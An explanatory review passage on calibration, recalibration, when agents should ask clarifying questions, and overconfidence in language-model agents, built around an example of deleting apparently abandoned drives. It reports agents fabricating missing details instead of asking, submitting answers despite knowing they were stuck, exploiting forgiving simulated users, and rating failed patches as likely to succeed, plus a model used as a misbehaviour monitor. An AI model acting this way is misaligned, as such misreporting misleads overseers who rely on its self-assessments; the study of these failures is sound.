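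*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes the cutoff calibration error for yes-or-no questions. For any range of stated probabilities, the error is the gap between the average stated probability and the actual frequency, multiplied by the share of cases in that range. The cutoff calibration error is the largest such error over all ranges. If it is small, moving the cutoff can't reduce the average loss by much.

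They also show why being close to a calibrated forecast isn't enough. In a version of their example, 95% of drives are abandoned, and an agent states 94.9% for every abandoned drive and 95.1% for every live one. Each figure is within 0.1 points of a calibrated forecast of 95% for every drive. Yet the agent deletes all the live drives and none of the abandoned ones, for an average loss of 9.5. The cutoff calibration error is almost 5 points, because the 5% of drives rated above 95% are all in use. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) notes that the measure's main guarantee covers only rules under which an agent becomes more willing to act as the probability rises. A rule that deleted the drives with the lower probability would do much better here.

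### Recalibration

If an agent's probabilities are wrong in a consistent way, somebody can correct them using past cases with known outcomes. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts each stated probability s into a new one:

new probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × s)))

Platt scaling sets a and b to the values that make the observed outcomes most likely. A curve with only two adjustable numbers can have the wrong shape. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which Platt scaling leaves the forecasts miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

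Isotonic regression instead fits a series of steps, and requires only that a higher stated probability never gets a lower new one. Suppose an agent has rated 100 drives at 90%, 100 at 95% and 100 at 99%, and that 80, 88 and 85 of them were abandoned. Fewer drives were abandoned in the 99% group than in the 95% group, so isotonic regression combines the two. The agent's 90% becomes 80%, and its 95% and 99% both become 86.5%. After this correction, an agent with no access to the log leaves alone the drives it rated at 99%, which it used to delete. Rossellini and colleagues prove a limit on the cutoff calibration error of isotonic regression, and this limit shrinks as the number of past cases grows.

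Recalibration corrects an average bias with little data. Lin and colleagues tested agents that looked up answers to questions and stated their chance of success after each step. Recalibrating with 25 labelled runs reduced the calibration error in about three quarters of trials, and using 200 runs reduced it in almost every trial.

But neither method can improve discrimination, because isotonic regression and an upward-sloping Platt curve keep the cases in the same order, apart from ties. Lin and colleagues found an extreme example when Llama 3.1 8B did simulated household tasks. Its stated chance of success was usually higher in runs that failed, with an AUROC of 29%. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order, so it gave nearly every case the same probability. The calibration error fell from 65 points to almost zero, and the AUROC was 50%. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) warns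 that methods that flatten scores this way can reach near-zero calibration error, so it does not highlight the lowest errors in its tables.

A single correction also can't remove biases that differ between situations. In the question-answering test, recalibration reduced the overall error from 12.5 to 2.8 points but left the agent's overconfidence late in its runs almost unchanged. A separate correction for late steps might help, but only a few runs lasted that long.

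### How many cases a high threshold needs

An agent should delete a drive without checking the log only if it is more than 99.5% sure, so the company would want evidence that the agent is wrong less than 0.5% of the time when it is that sure. If the error rate were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be 0.995^n, which falls below 5% at 598 cases. So it takes about 600 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%.

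| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One error among the 600 raises the requirement to about 950 cases. A good agent can also easily fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.2%, it has only a 30% chance of getting through 600 cases without an error.

All 600 cases must be drives that the agent rates above 99.5%. If it rates one drive in ten that high, the company needs about 6,000 drives to find 600. The company must also check whether each drive was really abandoned, for example by asking the owner. Cases where mistakes share a cause, such as a fault in the log, provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

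With the log available, the company may do better to keep checking it than to collect this evidence. Even when a drive is certain to be abandoned, deleting it without a check gains only 1 more than checking first. Asking the owner about 600 such drives is worth about 590 less than checking the log for them, so the company would have to delete at least another 590 drives without a check to make up the difference. The evidence is worth more where no easy check exists, or where an agent makes the same kind of decision many thousands of times.

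Measuring calibration at every probability is harder still. Rossellini and colleagues prove that no method can reliably estimate the expected calibration error for every possible predictor whose probabilities vary continuously. Their own measure, the cutoff calibration error, can be estimated, but the formula that guarantees the estimate's accuracy requires about 80 million cases to get within a quarter of a percentage point. Far fewer would probably be enough in practice.

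### When the kind of task changes

Past cases are evidence about future ones only if they are similar. Suppose an agent is calibrated at a company where 90% of unused-looking drives are abandoned, and it gives one drive a 98% chance of being abandoned, or odds of 49 to 1. The odds before it examined the drive were 9 to 1, so the evidence multiplied them by 5.4. At a company where only half of such drives are abandoned, the same evidence gives odds of 5.4 to 1, or 84%. An agent that still states 98% and deletes the drive loses 21 on average.

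*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a model trained to give calibrated probabilities for decisions, as a detector of AI misbehaviour on 31 benchmarks. Its calibration error was 4.7 points with all the cases pooled, but the median error on individual benchmarks was 16.8 points, compared with the 7.4 that chance alone would produce in samples of that size. Jev still ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 91%, but its average probability on a benchmark was typically 12.5 points away from the actual rate of misbehaviour. *StartLux-Decision* tested Jev on its own problems, which involve explicit computation, and measured an error of 13.8 points.

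Errors can also cancel when averaged across tasks. In the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But under individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low, for loan approvals, to 27 points too high, for toxic comments. The underestimates on loans would not help a company that used the model only for content moderation.

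Training for calibration helps, but the improvement carries over only partly to new tasks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one such training method. When the researchers combined several answers to each question, the method reduced calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of task and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. After training, the model was still about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks as it had been on familiar ones before training.

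If a company expects errors but doesn't know their direction, it can move the threshold. Rothblum and Yona choose the threshold that limits the worst possible loss. Suppose the agent can only delete a drive or leave it alone, and its probabilities may be off by up to 8 points either way. If it states 97%, the true probability could be anywhere from 89% to 100%. Deleting the drive could lose 12, while leaving it alone could forgo at most 10, so the agent should leave it alone. These two possible losses are equal at a stated probability of 98%, which becomes the new threshold. If the error can be as large as 10 points, the agent should never delete. If the error is at most 5 points, the threshold stays at 95%, because deleting and leaving the drive alone then have the same possible loss at that probability.

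They tested a similar adjustment on 2,159 patients with brain injuries. A model that predicted deaths well overall was much less calibrated for patients who had been short of oxygen. At some thresholds, using it for those patients was worse than ignoring it. An adjustment that allowed for an average error of 20 points removed this harm. But when they allowed for that much error in a model trained on plenty of data from similar patients, the extra caution led to worse decisions.

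### Getting a probability from a language model

A language model does not automatically supply a probability that its next action is right. Lin and colleagues compare the main ways of getting one:

| Method | How it works | Access needed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | Text output | About one normal run |
| Repeated sampling | Run the model several times and count how often it agrees with itself | Text output | One run per sample |
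| Token probabilities | Read the probabilities the model assigned to its own words | Token probabilities | One run |
| Trained probe | Train a small classifier to predict errors from the model's internal activity | Internal activity and, usually, labelled cases | About one run |

The simplest way to get a stated confidence is to show the model a question and its own answer and ask for a number from 0 to 100. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses another method, called P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true or false and reads the probability it assigned to "true". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses token probabilities to refine a stated number. The model chooses a digit from 0 to 9, where 9 means 90% to 100%, and its confidence is the average of the midpoints of the digits' ranges, weighted by the probability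 it gave each digit. A model that gives 60% probability to the digit 9 and 40% to the digit 5 has a confidence of 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 55% = 79%, although its written answer would probably be 9.

No method is reliably best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared repeated sampling, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 difficult science questions, using GPT-4.1-mini. Sampling followed correctness most closely and stated confidence was better for deciding which questions to leave unanswered, but all the differences were within the margin of error. The paper concludes that none of the three is reliable enough to use alone when deciding whether to answer. Even 50 cases without an error would be too few to support a threshold of 95%.

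Small models' internal activations may contain more information about their errors than their stated confidence does. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters usually report near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right. Probes of these activations reached AUROCs of 60% to 80% on the same questions, while stated confidence was close to chance. The questions had factual answers, though, and Lin and colleagues found no study testing whether a probe trained on such questions can also predict which of an agent's actions are wrong.

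Their own experiments tested only stated confidence, and compared it with simply counting the steps an agent had taken. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether a run would succeed:

| Signal | Qwen2.5 32B, questions | Qwen3.5 9B, household tasks | Llama 3.1 8B, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 59% | 53% | 29% |
| Confidence in each step so far, multiplied together | 63% | 73% | 66% |
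| Number of steps taken | 56% | 76% | 77% |

Step count predicted failure well on the household tasks because failing runs tended to continue until the 50-step limit. It barely predicted errors by a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the questions, where runs were short and stated confidence was a better predictor. Before relying on an agent's stated confidence, a company should therefore check on its own tasks that this confidence predicts errors better than a simple measure such as step count.

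Repeated sampling is also harder to apply to actions than to answers, because it's harder to tell whether two actions agree. Two answers agree if they mean the same thing, but two differently written database queries may return the same result, and the same command may have a different effect once the files have changed. An agent also can't repeat an irreversible action, such as deleting a drive, to see how often it's right. It can ask itself ten times beforehand whether the drive is abandoned, but if it misreads the log in the same way each time, all ten answers will agree and be wrong.

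## Whether agents ask about what matters

An agent deciding whether to delete a drive that looks abandoned could ask how large it is, who created it and whether anybody still needs it. Only some of the answers would change what the agent should do. Asking the other questions wastes the owner's time, and missing one that matters could lead the agent to delete data that is still in use. Researchers have tested how well agents choose questions in guessing games, planning tasks, coding and simulated medicine, and the results seem to conflict.

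### Calculating what a question is worth

*Value of Information*, by Dong, Hu and colleagues, gives an agent a procedure for deciding whether to ask the user something. It applies the same calculation as the testing thresholds to questions in ordinary language, with a language model supplying most of the numbers:

1. The model starts from a list of things the user might want and states a probability for each.
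2. It calculates the expected utility of every available action. The highest is the value of acting now.
3. It writes a few candidate questions, each with a fixed set of answers such as yes and no.
4. For each question, it predicts what the user would answer if each possibility on the list were true. Combined with the probabilities from the first step, this shows how likely each answer is.
5. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation, states its probabilities again and recalculates the value of the best action.
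6. It averages these values, weighted by how likely the answers are, and subtracts the value of acting now and a fixed cost for asking.
7. It asks the question with the highest net gain and starts again. If no question has a positive net gain, it acts.

Suppose the drive is 92% likely to be abandoned and the owner always knows whether it is. Asking whether anybody still uses it gains 7.2 on average, after subtracting 2 for asking. If no answer about the drive's size would raise the probability that it's abandoned above 95%, asking about the size just loses 2.

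Dong and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In the first, the model asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess was worth 1. In the second, it chose among 15 diseases, using cases from real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. In the third, it recommended one of three flights to a user after seeing that user's last five choices. In the fourth, it shopped for a product after the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the request.

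The researchers compared their procedure with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and continuing until the model's stated confidence reached a cutoff. They tuned the number of questions and the cutoff by hand. Their procedure needed no tuning, and by their count it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On the flight task, GPT-4.1 earned a reward of 0.36 after an average of 1.5 questions. When the number of questions was fixed, it needed four to earn the same reward. On the shopping task, the procedure tied with a 90% confidence cutoff. The researchers also seem to have counted small losses as matches. In the guessing games, with the lowest penalty per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the procedure and 14.40 when it always asked as many questions as the game allowed.

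Two examples show how the stakes affect the number of questions asked. Both used a penalty of 0.05 per question. In the animal game, the procedure stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although the model was only 55% sure. A 90% confidence cutoff led to the same guess after 17 questions. In the medical case, the model reached 90% confidence in a wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome, after nine questions, and the cutoff would have stopped there. The procedure estimated the value of another question at 0.70, so it continued to the 13th, by which point the diagnosis had changed to constipation.

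### How the estimates can fail

Apart from the payoffs and the cost of a question, every number in this calculation comes from the same language model. If the model is wrong about the user, it will also be wrong about how useful a question would be. Four kinds of error are possible with the drive:

- The agent may be overconfident. If it puts the probability of abandonment at 99.9% when 92% is correct, it values the owner's answer at 0.19, deletes the drive without asking and loses 6 on average.
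- It may expect clearer answers than people give. At a probability of 30%, a clear answer is worth 3 and asking gains 1. If the owner replies "I'm not sure" half of the time, the question is worth only 1.5, which is less than it costs.
- The truth may be missing from its list. An agent that considers only "abandoned" and "in use" has no reason to ask whether the law requires the company to keep the data.
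- It looks only one question ahead, so it misses plans like checking the log and then asking the owner.

Some evidence suggests that models overestimate how much the answers to their questions will help. The procedure's two clear losses were with Gemini 2.5 Flash at the highest penalties per question. The score combined ten animal games with one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20. At a penalty of 0.10 per question, the procedure scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, the procedure scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. With accurate estimates, the procedure can't do worse on average than asking nothing, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. Gemini therefore probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues also found that both models were less well calibrated on the medical cases than on the animals.

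A later test was less favourable. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, gave eight models customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Another language model rated the value of each question before seeing the reply. A question rated highly only if the task needed the answer, the user could supply it, and the agent could not find it in the conversation or with its tools. The researchers also measured the user's attention. Each question counted as 1, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable. The table shows the results on scales from 0 to 100:

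| Method | Task reward | Attention used | Value of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask freely | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Adapted value-of-information method | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
| Limit of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
| Same limit, with each question checked against earlier answers | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

The adapted method didn't save any of the user's attention, and its questions were worse than those of agents that asked freely. But the adaptation leaves out the most important part of the original, which is how much the answer would improve the final action. It only compares how much a question would reveal about the user's needs to a cutoff. The test is therefore mainly evidence against using information gain as a substitute for value. On a separate set of research tasks, the same adaptation used slightly less of the user's attention than asking freely, and its questions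 were slightly more valuable.

A simple limit on the number of questions saved more than half the attention and reduced the reward by about a tenth. It also raised the average value of the questions, which suggests that the models could identify their least valuable questions when they had to choose. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 earned more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any of the other six models.

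A user can also supply information by correcting something the agent has done. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes what the agent could achieve after such a correction in the value of acting, and compares that with the value of asking first. For a reversible step, acting may be the better way to find out. If the agent labels the drive "possibly unused", an owner who still needs it can remove the label, and the agent has not had to interrupt anyone.

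### Facts that change the plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured exactly how much each piece of missing information was worth, which none of the experiments above did. It used Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The agent receives a request and the organisation's records. An operator knows a few more facts about the day, for example that one truck has broken down. The agent can question the operator, run optimisation software and submit a plan. The operator can send up to 15 messages and answers only questions about a specific object, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

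A solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully stated problem, then scores the agent's plan. The loss is 0 for the best possible plan, 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one.

The solver also calculates how much each hidden fact matters, using a measure called minimax regret. A plan's worst-case loss is the larger of its losses when the fact holds and when it doesn't. The fact's regret is the smallest worst-case loss of any plan, which is the most an agent can lose by choosing the safest plan without asking. If one plan is best either way, the regret is 0.

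In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles. The records say vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. An agent that knows only the records incurs a regret of 0.353 from missing this fact. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important, but the same plan is best with or without that deadline. Tang and colleagues call the second deadline a twin of the first, and use twins to check whether agents ask about the facts that matter or about everything.

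Regret depends on what else the agent knows. Once it knows all the other facts, the regret for vehicle 1's deadline falls to 0.007, while the regret for a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from 0 to 0.141. A fact can also change the outcome without changing the decision. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the regret is 0.

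Regret, unlike the value of information, does not depend on probabilities. The safest choice for the drive is to leave it alone, which forgoes at most 10, so the regret is 10 whether the drive is 50% or 99.9% likely to be abandoned. Knowing whether it is abandoned is worth 5 at 50% but only 0.19 at 99.9%. A fact with a high regret is therefore worth asking about only if the agent has substantial doubt about it.

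The main experiment covered four models, with one run per task and a simulated operator:

| Model | Questions per task | Facts that matter learned | Twins learned | First plan unworkable | Loss of first plan | Loss when given every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
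| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

All four models planned much better when they had every fact from the start, so most of their losses came from facts they hadn't learned. The three models that regularly asked questions learned the facts that mattered only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than the twins. On 17 larger tasks, even that small difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

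The comparison with twins probably makes the agents' questions look worse than they were. In most tasks, a twin has no regret because its actual value makes no difference, but the agent can't know that value before asking. Vehicle 2's deadline of 10:40 doesn't affect the plan, but a deadline of 9:00 might have, so asking when it must return could be sensible. The rule against open questions also makes the tasks harder than real work, where a dispatcher who hears "anything unusual today?" would probably mention the broken truck. Neither point excuses an agent that submits an unworkable plan after using only half of its questions.

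### Why simulated users mislead

Most experiments on asking use a language model in place of the user, because people are too slow and expensive for thousands of conversations. Tang and colleagues tested how much this substitution matters on 22 tasks. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent, and the researchers repeated the tasks with an ordinary simulated operator.

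People wrote shorter replies than the simulated operator, but the two differed most after the agent submitted a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies, people rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. The simulated operator left that fact out in 7%. An agent can therefore do well with a simulated user by submitting a bad plan and waiting for a correction that a person often wouldn't give.

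The simulated operator affected scores less predictably, making the agent look worse at asking and slightly better at recovering. The agent's first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 48% with the simulated operator. After corrections, the figures were 8% and 6%. Tang and colleagues then built a second simulated operator that imitates the participants' habits, including holding back the correcting fact, and used it in the main experiment. On 24 tasks, DeepSeek's first plan was unworkable 14 times with the ordinary operator and 16 times with the new one, so the finding that agents miss important facts holds with either one.

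The method of Dong and colleagues depends on simulated users in a second way, because the agent imagines the user's answers to estimate how useful a question would be. If it imagines a user as forthcoming as the ordinary simulated one, it will overestimate the value of its questions.

### Obstacles that appear partway through

In Ask2Decide, nothing in the records shows that a fact is missing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on gaps they can notice as they work. It added three to five obstacles to each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks. In 42% of the obstacles, a necessary value was missing, such as how short a stop must be to count in a question about "quick pit stops" in motor racing. Another 36% were ambiguous requests, and 22% were contradictions.

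Agents could send questions to a simulated colleague, who answered those about the obstacles and replied "irrelevant question" to any others. Agents could almost never solve a task without these answers. They also had to start work before they could see most of the obstacles. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the obstacles in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description.

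The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that concern a real obstacle, with recall, the share of obstacles that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This formula gives a low score if either precision or recall is low. An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five obstacles has 80% recall and 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

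Ask-F1 penalises both missed and needless questions, but it doesn't account for how much harm either does. An agent that finds all five obstacles with 50 questions scores 18% and can finish the task. An agent that asks two questions, both relevant, scores 57% but can't finish, because every obstacle blocks the task. If each question loses 2 units of value, the first agent does better whenever finishing the task is worth more than 96 units.

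In April 2026, the models did badly. The table shows the share of tasks that each solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Databases, all information given | Databases, had to ask | Software, all information given | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

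The models failed in different ways. On databases, GPT-5.3-Codex asked one question per task and found 14% of the obstacles. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per task and found 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted its answer anyway. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which agents similarly tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them.

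Trinh and colleagues then showed that training helps. They trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks of one kind (database or software) and tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. The reward was 0.3 for each relevant question, minus 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus the share of obstacles the model had found by the end. Both precision and recall improved, and the model solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

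This reward implies a threshold for asking. In a task with four obstacles, a question that uncovers a new obstacle earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and an irrelevant question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward when the chance of uncovering an obstacle is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. The threshold is the same however busy the user is and however much damage a mistake would do.

Scores have risen quickly since April. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking at 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and Grok 4.7 at 76%. Claude Opus 4.6 was at 38%. It scored 24% in the original experiment, for both kinds of task together, so scores are comparable only within the ranking. Because the tasks are nearly impossible without the colleague's answers, the new models must be finding every obstacle in most of them. They may still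 ask many needless questions, which would lower their Ask-F1 but not the share of tasks they solve.

An agent's instructions matter as well as its model. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark with commercial coding agents. With their standard settings, OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code 3%. After the researchers added another way to ask questions and detailed instructions on when to ask, Codex solved 53% and Claude Code 15%. Codex responded strongly to being told it must ask or it would fail. Claude Code improved more when the researchers removed a clause that let it skip a question if it believed the code contained the answer.

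### Ordering tests in simulated emergencies

A Wharton School study gives a more favourable picture of an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, connected it to a simulator that medical students train on. The agent could talk to a virtual patient, examine them, order tests and give treatment while the patient's condition changed. It treated cases of pneumonia, stroke, heart failure and low blood sugar, 60 times each. In the three emergency-room cases, it stabilised the patient in 95% of runs, compared with 89% for students.

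During each run, the researchers asked the model through a separate channel how likely it considered each of four diagnoses. They measured how far each step moved the model's probability for the correct diagnosis. Of the agent's first two steps, 59% moved it by at least 5 points, and the average change was 10.5 points. Of the sixth and seventh steps, 29% did, and the average change was 5.4 points. The same decline appeared within the 67 runs long enough to compare early and late steps. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the agent ordered its most informative tests first, as an agent that chose tests by the value of their information would.

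The pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds, because beliefs settle under almost any order of tests as each result leaves less to discover. Showing that the agent chose a good order would require comparing it with a random order or with the order that students chose. The agent, which had not been told to save money, also spent more on tests than an experienced emergency physician, at $660 against $346 per case in the two cases that the physician completed.

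The study also describes the agent's probabilities as well calibrated, but its test can't establish that. The test groups the agent's statements by the probability given to the true diagnosis. Whenever that probability is above 50%, the true diagnosis must be the agent's first choice, so the 100% accuracy the study reports above 60% is guaranteed however well or badly calibrated the agent is. A proper test would group the statements by the probability the agent gave its first choice.

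Tests can also change an agent's beliefs without improving its decisions. In the pneumonia case, further tests lowered the average probability the agent gave to pneumonia from 64% to 47%, as it came to favour sepsis caused by the pneumonia. It named the expected diagnosis in 55% of runs but stabilised the patient in 88%. The tests that distinguished the two diagnoses changed its beliefs a great deal but may have mattered much less for the treatment.

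### What could reconcile the results

How much of the question the agent has to think of for itself explains the differences better than the age of the models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 are much older than the models that did badly on Ask2Decide. The medical simulator offers a menu of tests, and any textbook explains what each is for. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, the agent starts with a list of animals, diseases or preferences. In HiL-Bench, the agent has to notice a gap, but it can find an undefined term or a contradiction if it looks. In Ask2Decide, the records seem complete, and the agent has to imagine which of them might be out of date.

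GLM-5.3 Flash was tested on both of the last two benchmarks. It solved 56% of the tasks in the HiL-Bench ranking, which requires many well-aimed questions, but asked fewer than one question per task on Ask2Decide. Both benchmarks encouraged the agent to ask, so a lack of permission probably doesn't explain the difference. The wording may have mattered, since it strongly affected Codex. Developers may also have trained their newer models on tasks like those in HiL-Bench, most of which are public, and the skill may not carry over to tasks that give no sign that information is missing.

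The experiments also measure different things. The Wharton study measures how far a test moves the agent's beliefs, and Ask2Decide measures how much a fact could improve the plan. An agent that always asked the question that would teach it most about the situation could do well on the Wharton study's measure and still ask about twins as often as about the facts that matter, because a twin also gives it new information about the day.

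To separate these explanations, researchers could give the agents in Ask2Decide a list of possible questions, including those about the twins, and let them choose a few. If the agents chose well, their difficulty would be thinking of the questions, and a company could help by giving its agent a checklist. For a drive, the checklist might include yearly audits and legal duties to keep records. If the agents still chose twins as often, they would need help working out which answers could change the plan. Tang and colleagues suggest that the solver could provide this help by ranking the questions before the agent asks them.

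## Overconfident and overcautious agents

An agent that has thought of the right question may still not ask it, because it is too sure of the answer or because it needs too little certainty before it acts. An agent that is too unsure, or that needs too much certainty, asks or defers when it should act. Researchers have measured both the probabilities that language-model agents assign and the thresholds at which they act. Most of the models tested now have newer versions, and the more recent results are mixed.

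### How often coding agents expect to succeed

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether they would complete each of 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In these tasks, an agent changes real software, usually in several files. For each task, one run of a model wrote a patch (a set of code changes). Separate runs of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it and after it. The estimating runs could read the code but not the test results.

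| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Predicted halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Predicted three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after the work, when told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

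Every model's estimates of its success rate, both before and after the work, were at least twice the actual rate. When the models reviewed finished patches in the ordinary way, they gave 72% of the failed ones a rating of 70% or more. A company that used these ratings to decide which patches a person should review, and sent only those rated below 70%, would have let all of those failures through.

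Suppose a bad patch costs a company four times as much as a review. Under Chow's rule, an agent should then accept patches it rates more than 75% likely to work. An agent that gave every patch Gemini's average rating of 77% would accept them all. Since 78% of them fail, the company would lose about three times what it would spend on having a person review every patch.

Recalibration could bring the average estimate down to the true success rate, but it could not help the company choose which patches to review. Estimates made after the work had an AUROC of only 51% to 58%, where 50% is chance. Estimates made before the work used less information but did slightly better for all three models, at 53% to 64%. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch raises the reviewing model's confidence. In one task, the model estimated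 a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing the patch, but the patch failed.

A second opinion from another of the models would not have helped much. On 87% of tasks, all three models agreed beforehand on whether they would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The cause of this overconfidence is still unclear. In a small test, Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, which is some evidence against the idea that models favour their own work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found stated confidence well above the success rate, and proposes that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the runs that made the estimates in the SWE-bench Pro experiment had not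 written the patches, and they were about as overconfident before any patch existed.

### Doubt during the work

The models became less confident as they worked. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% at the start of a task, which was too high, to 17% near the end, which was below its true success rate. In runs where Claude was shown the finished patch, its average estimate was 61%, which was again too high.

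Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, but by about the same amount in successes and failures. Claude's fell slightly more in the tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than in those it failed (38 points). A rule that handed a task to a person when the agent's confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted good runs about as often as bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, because its confidence became better at separating successes from failures as it worked. Its AUROC rose from 49% a quarter of the way through to 64% at the halfway point, although it still expected to succeed far too often.

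### Looking for bugs instead of confirming success

Telling the reviewing agent to find bugs before giving an estimate lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. In one task, a patch was supposed to add a book identifier to search results. The ordinary reviewer approved the one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Bug-finding reviews cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

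An instruction like this can help in two ways. It can lower every estimate by the same amount, which improves calibration when most patches fail but doesn't help in choosing between them. Or it can lower the estimates for bad patches more than those for good ones. For GPT, Kaddour and colleagues found only the uniform drop, 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, and Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates gave much better calibration without extra reviews. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for good patches and 18 for bad ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Neither difference was statistically significant, though both models may have been detecting faults.

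Even with the new instruction, the models gave 45% of failed patches at least a 70% chance of success. Taking 12 points off every estimate could also make an agent overcautious if it succeeds nine times in ten and already knows it.

### Newer models

A more capable model can appear better calibrated without being any better at predicting which tasks it will solve. A model that always estimates a 77% chance of success is badly overconfident if it solves 22% of its tasks and almost perfectly calibrated if it solves 77%. Evaluations of newer models therefore need to report both the average error and how well the estimates separate successes from failures.

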